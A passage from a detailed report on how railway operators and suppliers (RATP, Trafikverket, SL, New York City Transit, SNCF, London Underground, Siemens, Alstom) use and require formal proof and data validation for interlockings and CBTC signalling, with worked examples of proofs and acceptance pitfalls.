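Bonvoisin, who headed the RATP division responsible for reliability and safety, made the strongest claim for PERF. He wrote in 2016 that "each time it has been used" it had revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and that RATP was able to have them fixed before the line opened. His colleague Dmitrieva reported in 2014 that PERF had uncovered safety-critical bugs, and two other colleagues, Blanc and Ordioni, told an audience in 2019 that by using formal methods they were "100 % sure to discover problems".

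All of them worked for RATP. None of them gives the number of bugs, how serious they were, or how many times RATP had used PERF by then. The only specific discrepancy they describe in delivered software is the mismatch over the front cab on line 13, and Dmitrieva doesn't say whether it was dangerous. The claim is still believable, because it resembles what happened on SACEM and because RATP's engineers had little reason to advertise that their suppliers' validated software kept turning out to be unsafe. But here too, nobody can tell how much of the result came from the proof engine and how much from the engineers' close reading of the requirements.

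Bonvoisin wrote that the first use of PERF on a project costs about as much as conventional assessment, largely because RATP has to adapt its tools to the supplier's development method. The cost then falls sharply with each new version, since the laboratory can rerun the proof instead of repeating the analysis. He added that replacing validation tests with retrospective proof had cut the total validation work by "roughly 25%". The figure is in a footnote, without the hours, the project's name or the number of versions covered. It is hard to use without the number of versions because, by Bonvoisin's account, the saving comes from changes. A buyer that expects one delivery and few updates shouldn't budget for a 25% saving.

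Time may matter more than cost. Dmitrieva points out that PERF can run while the supplier is still testing, which shortens the project. For this to work, the contract has to give the operator early versions of the code. Otherwise the first counterexample may turn up a few weeks before the opening.

### Checking the configuration data

A site can still be dangerous despite a sound proof about its interlocking's general software if somebody has entered a signal's position wrongly. In 2019 a French high-speed train running under ETCS, the European train control system, went through points limited to 100 km/h at 165 km/h at La Milesse, on the line from Paris to Rennes. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports that the French accident investigator afterwards recommended formal-proof tools, along with verification and testing, for evaluating how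 ETCS data is validated.

Data is easier to check than software in one respect. It doesn't change while the system runs, so the tool needs no induction. It only has to evaluate each rule for every item. One of Lecomte and Germain's rules concerns balises, the beacons fixed to the track, which are installed in groups. For any two different balises b₁ and b₂ in the same group and on the same stretch of track:

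|position(b₁) − position(b₂)| ≥ 5 m

The tool tries every pair and reports any that are too close.

People used to check the data against the rules by hand. Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel (2012), in *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways*, put the work at more than six months for 100,000 items of data and 200 rules, and Lecomte later wrote of 1,000 rules. The data also kept changing during the checks, as surveyors replaced planned positions with real ones. RATP had a special tool for line 14, written in more than 300,000 lines of C++, but it proved too difficult to maintain or to adapt to other metro lines.

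Its replacement is OVADO, which RATP first intended for line 13 and redesigned in 2009 to work on any line. Engineers write the rules in the mathematical language of B, and OVADO evaluates them with two independent components whose results must match. In a trial on line 13's data, it checked 125 rules in five minutes. RATP has since used it for lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

OVADO first compares the engineers' spreadsheets with the safety rules, then compares the spreadsheets with the files that the supplier's tool generates for the trains and trackside computers. The second comparison is needed because the tool could write a wrong value even when the spreadsheet is correct.

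Data checks can also support a software proof. The layout data for one of line 5's five zone controllers was 150,000 lines of HLL. In the train-tracking project, Blanc and Ordioni left this data out of the proof and assumed only general rules about the layout, for example that each set of points belongs to a single track section. They then confirmed that the real data for lines 1 and 5 satisfied those rules. An operator that works this way can add a siding without repeating the software proof, as long as a new data check shows that the changed layout still satisfies the rules.

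RATP still buys this work from outside. In September 2025 it chose CLEARSY to validate track layout data and CBTC settings, according to CLEARSY's *Safety is not an option* (2025). CLEARSY (2025) also carried out an independent second review of the data for line 6, using more than 260 automated checks that it could repeat on each new version. RATP planned to put the line 6 system into service in early 2026. Suppliers use the same kind of tool. Siemens has run CLEARSY's for several years on data describing the railway as built, according to CLEARSY's *Safe validation of railway track topology* (2026). These are a vendor's announcements, and they don't include the number of errors the checks found. In an older project, Siemens and the University of Düsseldorf checked 373 properties and assertions about the data for the San Juan metro in 17 minutes and found that four were false.

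A clean result covers only the rules the tool can evaluate. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules in the ETCS specifications, but their track data is enough to check only 43. The other 104 depend on the exact bits a balise transmits, how the train's computer reacts, or operating knowledge. A buyer should ask for the list of rules left out and the evidence that covers each one.

The buyer should also ask who wrote the included rules. Lecomte and Germain had a language model draft theirs, then used the solver and human reviewers to decide which to keep. The tools rejected one generated scenario that was correctly written but illegal. The solver is less help with a rule that is too lenient, because some bad data passes along with the good. Lecomte and Germain therefore keep a data set with deliberate errors, which the rules are supposed to reject. Any buyer can keep a similar data set.

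The checking tool may itself have faults. OVADO uses redundancy to guard against them. *A Correct-by-Construction Checker for Validation of Railway Data* (2026) instead presents a checker that is formally proved correct, except for the code that reads and writes files. The checker is about as fast as similar tools without such a proof.

### How acceptance goes wrong

The list of properties to be proved may be incomplete. Program A satisfies the property in the example, but it would also move the points in front of a train that is about to reach them, because no one required proof that it wouldn't. A program that never moved the points would also satisfy the property, so the operator still needs functional tests.

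The operator can look for missing properties by deliberately introducing faults into the software. If an engineer replaces Program A with Program B and every property still passes, either the change is harmless or a property is missing. Faults found in testing can also reveal missing properties, so someone should check which property ought to have caught each one. If there is none, the operator should add one and withhold acceptance until the engine has proved it. This is usually quick because the translation and the model of the surroundings already exist.

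Program B can pass because of a false assumption, such as that no train ever arrives while a request is present. Engineers add assumptions to rule out counterexamples that look impossible, and they can easily exclude too much by accident. Blanc and Ordioni warn their students about implicit hypotheses. If two assumptions contradict each other, the engine can prove anything. A simple safeguard is to try to prove something that should be false, such as "the section is never occupied". If the proof succeeds, the assumptions have excluded every case in which a train occupies the section.

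Assumptions also connect one proof to another. The train-tracking proof assumes that points do not move under a train, which an interlocking proof has to establish. The operator needs a list showing where each assumption is proved, or who ensures it holds. It should check that list for circles, where the interlocking and the zone controller rely on each other. A circle can be harmless if each proof relies only on what the other system did in earlier cycles, because then neither system can be the first to fail. If they rely on each other in the same cycle, both could fail together without contradicting either proof.

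James and colleagues found similar trouble at the edges of an interlocking's area, where some safety principles held only if the neighbouring interlocking behaved in a certain way. They documented these assumptions and let the engineer run the check with or without them. An operator should run it both ways, because comparing the results shows where safety depends on the neighbouring interlocking.

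PERF covers the application software and its data, but not the operating system, the drivers that read the inputs, or the processor. If the supplier delivers Program A with a valid proof, but the input driver passes on each reading one cycle late, the computer will behave exactly like Program B.

The operator has to ask for other evidence for everything outside the proof. For the driver, this could be a measurement of how old a reading may be when the program uses it, followed by a test on the real hardware with a train arriving at the worst moment. PERF can extend the proof a little by showing that generated source code behaves like the SCADE model it came from, but this doesn't cover the compiler, which runs afterwards. The operator should also confirm that the installed program was built from the version that was proved, because it is easy to get this wrong when the software changes until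 the last week.

The supplier of Program B could object that the counterexample is unrealistic because the bad command lasts for only one cycle, too short for the points to react. Siemens's engineers met many such cases, which James and colleagues call "fleeting outputs". The signalling engineers were not too concerned, because the output changed back faster than anyone could observe on the railway. The tool therefore has an option to ignore fleeting outputs, but James and colleagues say an engineer should switch it on only after studying the original counterexample carefully.

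Program B shows why. Suppose the parties agree to weaken the property so that it forbids only a command that lasts for two cycles in a row while the section is occupied. Program B's second command depends on the first cycle's reading, so it could break this property only if the section were both occupied and free in the first cycle. That is impossible, so Program B now passes with a valid proof. It is safe if the motor that drives the points needs a sustained signal, but if a brief pulse is enough to start the motor, the points move under the train.

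The operator should therefore not settle the question by opinion. It can ask the supplier for a test report showing the shortest command to which the motor responds, and add that figure to the list of assumptions so that a maintenance team that later fits a different motor knows to check it. The engine then has to run again, because it may have stopped at the first violation and there may be others. In this case, though, the operator would do better to reject the delivery, because the supplier only has to replace one variable.

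## SNCF, London Underground and other operators

Pete Duggan, chief engineer at Siemens Rail Automation, names four operators whose contracts "mandate the use of formal proof" before a new interlocking or CBTC system goes into service: RATP, New York City Transit, Stockholm Metro and Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration. His article in Rail Engineer is undated, though the company names in it suggest the mid-2010s.

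The RATP entry overstates what RATP required. According to Bonvoisin, RATP was by then asking for B or a method of equivalent proving capacity, and some suppliers answered with methods that involved no proof. Duggan also had a reason to promote proof, since Siemens had been working on it with Prover Technology. For both reasons, the other three entries need support from the operators themselves. "Mandate" could also mean that an operator writes proof into the contract, carries out or commissions the proof itself, or only encourages it, as RFI did.

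### Sweden: Trafikverket and Stockholm Metro

Trafikverket's predecessor, Banverket, began in 1995 to rewrite its signalling rules in mathematical logic. Eriksson and Johansson (1998), in *Using Formal Methods For Quality Assurance Of Interlocking Systems*, explain that reviewing interlocking designs by hand was slow and tedious, and took specialists who were scarce. The new specification had to suit any type of interlocking, so it described only how the signalling must behave. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, concern a single set of points:

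occupied ⇒ locked

locked ⇒ (commanded_left_now = commanded_left_before)

Suppose a train is standing on the points and the interlocking sends them a command to move. If the interlocking treats the points as locked, it breaks the second rule, and if it treats them as unlocked, it breaks the first. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the requirement by choosing a convenient definition of "locked".

Banverket tried the specification on the relay interlocking at Brunna, a small station near Uppsala with two sets of points and eight main signals. The safety-critical part had about 80 relays. A theorem prover found a dangerous design error in a few minutes. According to Eriksson and Fahlén's *An Interlocking Specification Language*, the interlocking could lock a route without its overlap, the stretch beyond the end of the route that has to stay clear in case a train fails to stop. A train that overran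 could have hit another one. Banverket then had to modify some 20 to 30 other interlockings of the same basic design.

This is better evidence for proof than most of what RATP has published, because the fault, the station and the consequences are all on record. The interlocking was also of an ordinary design that experienced engineers had inspected for years. They could see the error easily once they knew which traffic situation to look at, but they had never thought of that situation. The few minutes of computing depended, however, on years of work on the specification, which exposed flaws in Banverket's rules before anyone had proved anything.

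The work at Brunna led Banverket to go further. Since 1978 Banverket had installed more than 130 computer-based interlockings built from standard modules, which changed so rarely that its engineers could check each one very thoroughly. A new generation of small interlockings, however, would have largely different safety logic at every station. Eriksson and Johansson wrote that Banverket planned to require formal verification in the review before it commissioned any of them. This is the closest match to Duggan's description in anything written by the operators on his list, but it was a plan in a conference paper, not a contract.

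The contract for the new interlockings gave Banverket a different reason to use formal language. Banverket had written the functional specification in plain language and considered it good. The draft CENELEC standards required an outside validator to judge independently whether the system complied with it, and the validator kept finding gaps and ambiguities. On an older project, Banverket and the supplier would have agreed on an interpretation each time. This validator objected that it could not help interpret the specification and then assess the result independently. All the parties agreed to rewrite the specification in a fully formal language. Any buyer that relies on an outside assessor could have the same problem, even if it has no interest in proof, and would do better to check its specification for ambiguities before signing the contract.

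Banverket also tested whether its own staff could learn to do the work, and one of its engineers successfully verified a second interlocking. Eriksson and Fahlén report that engineers quickly learned to read and use formal specifications but found it harder to write new ones. Most of the effort went into defining ideas that seem obvious, such as which signal is the "next" one along the line. Eriksson and Johansson expected that, once the specifications and tools existed, people without signalling expertise could verify each new site. That now looks optimistic, since RATP and Siemens both needed signalling engineers to decide whether a counterexample could happen on a real railway.

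Banverket wanted an industry-wide specification language, partly because it feared that only one or a few suppliers would offer the tools, and that suppliers would use formal methods in ways that did not serve the railway's interests.

By 2010 Prover Technology had checked a number of relay interlockings in the Stockholm area. Larsson, Beylin and Helander (2010), in *Formell verifiering av CST ställverk*, an introduction to the method on Trafikverket's website, show how each relay coil in a circuit drawing becomes a formula. For example,

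coil_next = contact₁ ∧ contact₂ ∧ contact₃

means that the coil will carry current at the next step if, and only if, all three contacts are closed now. The client decided which faults the model should include. It chose the failure of any single relay coil and left out contacts that stick, which are dangerous but rarer. In earlier projects the client had also agreed to treat the manually controlled relays as fixed in their starting positions, so those proofs did not cover what happens when a signaller operates one. A specialist firm can do the mathematics, but only the railway can decide whether it can live with exclusions like these.

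Trafikverket has kept some expertise. *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting* (ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues, 2019) gives Trafikverket as the affiliation of two of its authors, Christer Löfving and Arne Borälv. Borälv had been Prover Technology's chief executive five years earlier, another sign of how small this field is. The regulator, the Swedish Transport Agency, leaves proof optional. Under its *Requirements on track side Control Command and Signalling system*, an applicant should follow the European standards and use an independent assessor. If Trafikverket requires proof today, it must do so in its contracts. Banverket's plan makes that plausible, but no current contract has yet been found to confirm it.

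SL, the Stockholm public transport company that owns the city's metro, licensed a tool for writing its own interlocking requirements, according to Prover Technology's *Stockholm Metro Licenses Prover iLock for Interlocking System Configuration and Requirement Generation* (2014). An engineer draws or imports the track layout, and the tool generates the requirements for that site from a formal library of Swedish signalling principles, adapted to SL. SL can give these requirements to a supplier developing new software, or use them to analyse an existing interlocking. By 2014 it had used the tool for computerised interlockings on one suburban line, Roslagsbanan, and relay interlockings on another, Saltsjöbanan.

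With a library, engineers don't have to remember every rule again for each station, and they can trace each local requirement back to a general principle. But if the library contains a mistake, the tool will repeat it everywhere. A licence for such a tool also doesn't oblige suppliers to prove anything, although it makes a contractual requirement for proof much easier to write. Duggan says SL had such a requirement, but his statement is the only evidence for it.

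### New York City Transit

In 2010, New York City Transit ordered a CBTC system from Thales for the Flushing line (subway line 7). It had ClearSy prove that the design was safe, and the work lasted until the end of 2012. According to Sabatier and Burdy's *System level formal verification* (2013), engineers from Thales and New York City Transit described the design, answered questions and confirmed each assumption. ClearSy, which took care not to redesign anything, worked out the safety argument, wrote it in mathematical form and proved it with Atelier B.

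ClearSy had to show that trains could not collide, that they could not derail on points that were unlocked or in the wrong position, and that trains under CBTC could not exceed their speed limits. The proof covered details such as how the train calculates its speed from wheel sensors, how gradients lengthen braking, and how old a radio message can be when it arrives. It did not cover the code or the relay circuits of the interlocking.

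The engineers' teaching example shows what a proof of this kind can find. A controller cancels a route while a train driven by hand is approaching its first signal. The signal turns red, and the interlocking waits for a fixed delay before it unlocks the points beyond. Two conditions should make this safe:

stopping time < unlocking delay

stopping distance < distance over which the driver can see the signal

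Two cases seem to cover every possibility. If the driver cannot yet see the signal, it will be red when it comes into view, and the driver will stop before reaching it. If the driver can already see the signal, the train will stop before the delay runs out. It may stop beyond the signal, but the interlocking will then detect the train and keep the route locked.

The argument depends on the driver being able to see the signal until the interlocking detects the train beyond it. In reality, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before the train reaches it, and the track circuit begins slightly after it. If a train is standing with its front in this gap when the controller cancels the route, the driver cannot see the signal turn red, and the interlocking has not detected that the train has passed it. When the delay runs out, the interlocking unlocks the points, and the driver may set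 off towards them. The remedy is to start the track circuit very close to the signal. A test team could easily miss the fault, because it would have to stop a train within a particular few metres of track to find it.

About half of ClearSy's effort went into finding the argument in ordinary language, a third into the mathematical models and their proof, and a sixth into writing up and proofreading. Meetings with Thales and New York City Transit averaged four hours a fortnight, so anyone who attended them all spent more than 200 hours in them. The computer-checked stage was still worth doing, because during it the team found that a train rolling backwards slightly at the start of emergency braking could upset the braking calculation. Nobody had checked whether the real gradients were steep enough for this to happen, though they probably weren't.

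The main product was a "book of assumptions" in plain English, which listed everything the proof relied on and who was qualified to confirm each item. ClearSy spent four days presenting the proof to New York City Transit's experts. They did not need to learn B, but they had to know their railway well enough to notice a false assumption. An operator without a laboratory like RATP's could copy this arrangement if it can spare its best signalling engineers for the meetings.

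ClearSy then carried out a second proof for the common interface specification that lets New York City Transit combine CBTC equipment from several suppliers. It could not examine any one supplier's internal design, so it wrote down what each supplier's equipment had to guarantee, much as it later did for Octys. Because ClearSy could reuse the Flushing models, the second proof took less than half the effort.

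The tenders' demands are less certain. In *Formal Validation and ERTMS Simulation*, Lecomte (2024) writes that a New York City Transit call for tender "mentioned Formal Methods", in an entry about the Culver, Queens Boulevard and Eighth Avenue lines. "Mentioned" is weaker than Duggan's "mandate", and the account comes from a contractor that did the work. New York City Transit certainly obtained proofs of its system design, but Duggan's wording suggests a proof of the delivered software.

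### SNCF

SNCF helped pay for Atelier B and its engineers developed their own way of proving interlockings, but it is not on Duggan's list. *Formal validation method and tools for French computerized railway interlocking systems* (Antoni and Ammad, 2008) presented the SNCF method while France was renewing the interlockings on its national network. The checks before commissioning took a long time and varied a good deal. Antoni and Ammad feared that, with tight budgets and increasingly complex systems, testers would cover less of each one.

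SNCF also had a reason to do the checking itself because, as Antoni and Ammad point out, it was responsible for putting every interlocking on the French network into service. A supplier could show its product worked in general, but SNCF had to be sure it was correct under French rules and on French track.

Their method is for interlockings whose logic is written as Petri nets, as in the PMI that RATP bought from Thales. Engineers write the safety properties as assertions and prove that the system always satisfies them. The proof covers both the specification and the software that implements it. The method also checks for superfluous conditions, presumably ones that hold trains back without making anything safer, which a proof of safety alone would not reveal. Prover's work in the Stockholm area had a similar second aim, because some of its requirements were meant to prevent needless stoppages.

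Antoni and Ammad expected proof to replace all the indoor checks and to fit easily into SNCF's test procedures. The outdoor checks would remain, since a proof about software cannot show that the cables are connected to the right signals. They also wanted the engineers who maintain the infrastructure to master formal methods, so that SNCF could modify and revalidate its interlockings. They argued that more safety need not cost more, but a journal version, *Formal Validation Method and Tools for French Computerized Railway Interlocking Systems* (2009), still presents the savings as expected. In *Practical formal validation method for interlocking systems* (2011), Antoni and Ammad ask whether the industry has finally recognised that nobody can deliver an absolute numerical safety target for software. Laprie had started from much the same premise in his study for RATP.

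More recently, SNCF has bought proof from an outside company, ClearSy. Lecomte lists two projects, a preliminary safety analysis of a regional version of ETCS between 2020 and 2024, and a safety proof for the line from Marseille to Ventimiglia between 2023 and 2026. The Marseille line is to use a hybrid form of ETCS in which the control system can divide the track into virtual sections and rely on trains to report their positions, so a wrong or ambiguous position is dangerous.

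Lecomte explains how such an ambiguity can arise. An ETCS train reports the last balise it read and the distance it has travelled since, counting backward movement as negative. On plain track this identifies one place. Now put a set of points just after the balise. A train nine metres past the balise could be on either branch, and its report would be the same:

(balise, +9 m)

While the train is moving normally, the radio block centre can work out which branch it is on from the route it has set. But if the crew switch the train off there and somebody restarts it later, the radio block centre may send it a movement authority for the wrong track. The official ETCS hazard log lists two remedies. Engineers can lay out the track so that every reported position is unambiguous, which is difficult in some places, or the radio block centre can allow for the ambiguity, which is likely to slow traffic.

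ClearSy wrote a small model of a related question, whether a train might report that it is in a given zone when it isn't. The model has 94 lines and 22 proof obligations, all proved with the help of two mathematical rules that engineers had to justify by hand. The answer depends on the layout of the points between the balise and the zone, and on the train reading every balise it passes. Trains occasionally miss one, but ClearSy argues that the awkward manoeuvres are also rare, so the two are unlikely to coincide. The proof therefore relies on an argument about probability, which may well be good enough, but SNCF has to decide whether to accept it.

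SNCF Réseau, the part of the group that manages the track, is replacing its old interlockings with a digital type called ARGOS. According to SNCF's *Our interlocking systems are going digital*, the first one entered service on 23 November 2025, on the 20 kilometres between Réding and Saverne in eastern France. SYSTRA's *Successful commissioning of the first ARGOS digital interlocking* (2025) credits five years of joint work between SNCF Réseau and a consortium led by Compagnie des Signaux. It is unclear whether SNCF Réseau asked for formal evidence during that work. Public sources show that SNCF has developed and commissioned proofs, but not that its contracts require suppliers to provide them.

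### London Underground

London Underground is not known to have required formal proof in any public contract or standard. It is also missing from Duggan's list, although Siemens was one of its signalling suppliers and he was therefore well placed to know what its contracts demanded. The omission proves little, because he offered examples and not a complete list.

Its contracts do contain other protections. London Underground's *Framework Agreement for Supply of Signalling Equipment, Services and Software Support* (2020), signed with Siemens, has clauses on quality assurance, inspection, intellectual property and escrow (a third party's safekeeping of material such as source code). If Siemens can no longer supply some equipment, it has 21 days to explain why. It must also propose solutions, which may include handing over drawings and tools, or a free licence to have the part made elsewhere.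 The technical requirements are in separate specifications for each line and control centre. LUL Nominee SSL's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2018), which restates a support contract with Thales for the signalling at Neasden depot, has a similar structure, with general terms on testing, inspection and quality plans and a separate specification.

These terms protect London Underground against losing its supplier, which RATP's proofs of the PMI could not do. A buyer needs both proofs and terms like these, but the published records don't show that either operator got both from the start.

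London Underground's most difficult purchase has been the signalling for its four sub-surface lines, the Metropolitan, District, Circle, and Hammersmith & City. Morby reports in *Thales lands £760m Tube signalling deal* that Bombardier won the work in June 2011 for £354 million. London Underground had picked a supplier that could not do the job, and Bombardier withdrew two and a half years later after admitting that fitting new signals to some of the network's oldest lines was too complex. In July 2015 Thales took over for £760 million, more than twice the original price. The two contracts may not cover exactly the same work, so the price difference doesn't reliably show how much choosing Bombardier cost.

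The second contract is also late. In *London Underground Four Lines Modernisation Programme* (2024), the operator's parent body, Transport for London (TfL), blames the delay mainly on the difficulty of developing, testing and commissioning complex software, but also on the pandemic and too few chances to close the railway. The 2015 plan was to run 32 trains an hour through the central area by May 2022. By June 2024 the new system was in use at 62 stations, but TfL had no firm date for the more frequent service and hoped to finish the last section of signalling in 2026. It attributed 75% of the programme's benefits to the signalling and 25% to the 192 new trains, which had arrived years earlier.

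The worst difficulties were at the boundaries between systems. North of Finchley Road, Metropolitan and Jubilee line trains share tracks, and trains from both lines enter and leave Neasden depot. Further out, Chiltern Railways runs manually driven trains on the Metropolitan line. TfL describes extensive testing away from the site, followed by tests on the track during weekend closures, which it had to fit around events at Wembley. In August 2023, it also corrected two software problems in sections already in service. It doesn't say whether either problem affected safety or mention formal proof.

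A demand for proof in 2011 might have exposed a bidder that did not understand the railway, if London Underground had asked each bidder to prove something about a real junction. A general promise to use formal methods would have revealed much less, because the difficulty Bombardier reported was the complexity of old lines rather than the correctness of its code. After 2015, proof could have reduced the number of tests that required closing the line, since a proof tool doesn't need the track. It would not have guaranteed that the programme finished on time, as SACEM in Paris entered service a year late despite extensive proof.

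The sub-surface case is more useful as a warning about assessing bidders. TfL's own assurance team and an independent advisory group review the programme continuously, but their published role is to review the investment as a whole, and there is no sign that either analyses a supplier's code. London Underground may have engineers who do, but if so, their work is not public in the way that RATP's, Banverket's and SNCF's is.

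### How the operators compare

Duggan's list is only partly supported. The three operators he names besides RATP have all made serious use of formal methods, but none has published a contract clause requiring proof of delivered software. Such requirements may be spreading faster for configuration data. Lecomte reported in 2024 that some calls for tender required formal data validation, though he did not name the buyers. A data validation clause is much easier to write because the buyer can attach its list of rules.

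| Operator | What it demanded or did | In-house capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP | Required B by contract for Météor, later accepted an equivalent, and now runs proofs itself | Software laboratory, 30 people in 2014 | Good: its own engineers, including Bonvoisin |
| Trafikverket | Formal specification in a 1990s contract, and a plan to make proof mandatory; current requirement unconfirmed | Some specialists, with help from Prover | Good for the 1990s (Eriksson and Johansson); since then mainly Duggan |
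| New York City Transit | Commissioned system-level proofs; a tender "mentioned" formal methods | Signalling experts who checked assumptions; ClearSy did the proofs | Fair: its contractor (Sabatier and Burdy) and Duggan |
| Stockholm Metro | Generates formal requirements; contractual proof reported | Licensed tool; hired RATP's laboratory as assessor | Fair for the tool (Prover Technology); for the contract, only Duggan |
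| SNCF | Developed its own proof method and commissioned proofs; no contractual requirement found | Engineers who developed the method; ClearSy for recent proofs | Fair: its own engineers (Antoni and Ammad) and its contractor |
| London Underground | No requirement for proof found | Programme reviewers; no proof team found | Limited: committee paper (TfL) and general contract terms |

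## When suppliers or regulators lead

Most of the operators described so far asked for proof or paid for it. The signalling companies made the early attempts at proof on Britain's main lines, and civil aviation regulators accept proof but do not require it. The British and American defence departments required formal methods for a time, then stopped.

### Siemens's attempts on British interlockings

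In 2001, Siemens Rail Automation, then Invensys Rail, tried to prove that an interlocking met its safety requirements. It worked with the National Physical Laboratory, which distributed Prover Technology's tools in Britain. Pete Duggan recalls in Rail Engineer that the safety principles belonged to experienced signalling engineers, and that written requirements in today's sense did not exist. Requirements that had seemed clear turned out to be imprecise. An experienced tester can use knowledge of the railway to fill such gaps, but a proof tool cannot. The tools also caused trouble, and Siemens decided the approach was not commercially viable.

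Siemens returned to formal proof several years later because the second version of its Westrace interlocking could hold ten times as much configuration data as the first, which left more room for mistakes. Siemens also saw a chance to sell the new version to Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's main-line tracks.

Siemens and Prover Technology built a prototype using the line from Shrewsbury to Crewe. They wrote the design, test and safety rules once, as a general library, then entered the track plan and matched the names in it to the interlocking's inputs and outputs. The tools used these to generate the interlocking data, test cases and local safety requirements, then simulated and verified the result. The run took less than 40 minutes "once set up". That figure excludes the work of writing the library and the several rounds in which the engineers revised the safety requirements,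 but it does show how long a repeat would take after a change to the layout.

Siemens found it harder to justify trusting the tools, so it gave the generated data no safety credit, put it through the company's existing checks, and finally ran it through Prover Certifier. John McDermid of the University of York, who independently assessed the process, praised this caution and warned that formal methods "are not a panacea".

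On a later contract for an overseas metro, Siemens used only the final proof. Its testers checked three versions of the data conventionally, and the proof tool alone checked the fourth. The safety requirements came from two completed projects, but some were still ambiguous or conflicting. Duggan expected the tool to replace conventional testing of the data for future changes to that system. In Britain, Siemens was still running the tool alongside conventional tests.

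Siemens also worked with Swansea University from 2007 to 2022 on a separate verifier. James and colleagues began with two small interlockings and five safety principles. Even these were difficult for the solvers of the time, so the researchers removed every line of logic that could not affect the property being proved. On average, this cut one program from 331 lines to 60 and the other from 238 to 25. A later version checked about ten interlockings, the largest with 12,000 lines, and found mistakes that Siemens considers undetectable by testing.

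The verifier was still not a standard step in Siemens's work. Many properties remained undecided, and nobody had made the business case. James and colleagues planned to run it alongside ordinary development and record the costs of both, a comparison few in this field have made. They also hoped that rail authorities would one day accept its proofs as evidence for certification. Until then, Siemens would have to pay for both the proofs and all the usual tests.

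### Alstom, SafeCap and Network Rail's demand

The most common computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines is Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two manufacturers developed in the 1980s. Its configuration data is complex enough to count as a program, and mistakes in that data caused unsafe failures on the railway. Minkowitz writes in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models* that every reported incident resulted from an error in the conditions under which points are free to move.

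Network Rail responded by requiring its data suppliers to use automatic tools to check for such errors. It did not insist on formal proof, but the requirement was still hard to meet. Some companies offered automatic testing that could not guarantee enough coverage. Others offered general-purpose provers, which needed specialists and a translation of the data. Network Rail judged these provers to be of little practical use on large sites.

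Alstom, where Minkowitz worked, wrote its own tool. An engineer describes an unsafe state in a notation close to the one signalling engineers already use. One example, put into symbols, is

¬normal_before ∧ normal_now ∧ (subroute₁_locked ∨ subroute₂_locked)

A state is unsafe if the points have just moved to their "normal" position although part of a route over them was locked. The tool starts from a safe state and follows every relevant step the data allows until it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. It can check all the points in an area of medium complexity in a few minutes, but a single set of points at the boundary between interlockings can take several days.

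The tool cannot finish unless it first hides the data that its rules class as irrelevant. A buyer should examine those rules closely, because a wrong rule could hide a fault. Some of the rules depend on Network Rail's conventions for naming track sections. The tool also assumes that someone has checked the interlocking's start-up behaviour separately.

In a demonstration, the tool found errors that Network Rail already knew about. This gave Network Rail the confidence to keep Alstom as an approved supplier. Network Rail later hired the company to check interlockings in service. Alstom had chosen the method, but it was responding to a customer that might have stopped buying its product.

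Cost seems to have mattered more when Alstom tried a model checker from Systerel, since Alstom was looking for cheaper verification. ter Beek and colleagues report that Alstom later used the tool for metro interlockings in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. They also list work with it on Trafikverket's ESTER project from 2018 to 2020, and on SNCF's ARGOS interlockings since 2023. Formal proof has therefore accompanied recent purchases by Trafikverket and SNCF, but ter Beek and colleagues do not say whether the contracts required it.

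SafeCap, a tool from Newcastle University and the engineering company SYSTRA, meets the same British demand in another way. Instead of following sequences of states, it checks whether any single step could break a safety property, as in the induction that RATP uses. The number of statements to prove is

safety properties × possible steps

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for three projects. Verifying the largest, which had 55 properties and 112,560 steps, or about 6.2 million statements, took 265 seconds on a 16-core computer. By comparison, a typical interlocking has roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰ potential states.

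The tradeoff for this speed is false alarms. Iliasov and colleagues put the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 provable statements, which would still allow about 600 in the largest project. A signalling engineer has to separate them from real errors and from deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another.

SafeCap also reports "vulnerabilities", where the data is safe only because of a rule elsewhere. For instance, the data may test only the last part of a route over some points, because the interlocking always releases the earlier parts first. If someone later changed the order of release, the points could become unsafe even though the data for those points was the same. These warnings are especially useful to an infrastructure manager that will keep altering the same interlocking for decades.

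By 2022 SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 on live commercial projects. SYSTRA's *SafeCap* reports that the trials, on data not in service, exposed previously unknown errors. Some would have let points move under a train. A cross-industry group led by Network Rail approved the tool, but only as an addition to manual checking and testing. SafeCap's developers were preparing a safety case for replacing some of that work. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that SafeCap still covers only some of the checks that an interlocking's data needs.

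The developers, who were promoting SafeCap, had also offered a financial reason to use it. *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) forecast that the tool could save 5–10% of the cost of preparing data, and several months, by catching errors before the independent testers did. But the first commercial orders came because of a new industry requirement for automated verification, presumably the one that Alstom had faced.

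Customers were therefore responsible for more of this "supplier-led" proof than the label suggests. Siemens had the clearest internal reason to worry about errors, because its data sets were larger. The best evidence that cost was a motive comes from outside Britain. After using B on New York's Canarsie line, Siemens's team concluded that the whole development, including certification, had cost less than it would have with conventional methods. Ter Beek and colleagues repeat this conclusion but give no figures.

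A supplier can also drop a method that has served it well. From the early 1980s until 1993, IBM's laboratory at Hursley in England worked with Oxford University to specify parts of CICS, its transaction-processing software, in the formal notation Z. The project won a Queen's Award in 1992, and *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2022) reproduces IBM's evidence that the teams found problems earlier. But when some of the people involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Thomas partly blame the way Hursley had trained its engineers in an earlier formal method. It had sent individuals on courses more or less at random, whereas IBM's laboratory in Böblingen had trained whole project groups.

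### Certification credit in civil aviation

British rail regulators have put pressure on the buyer instead of prescribing a method to suppliers. On 20 October 2017, the signalling on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales lost data on temporary speed restrictions, which is safety-critical. Accident investigators recommended that Network Rail define its own role as the client for such software, including how it chooses competent suppliers, monitors their verification and reviews independent assessments. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023) reports that this led to an industry standard, RIS-0745-CCS. Network Rail's licence obliges it to follow that standard or an equivalent. The recommendation does not mention formal proof, but a buyer that followed all of it would be much better placed to ask for such proof.

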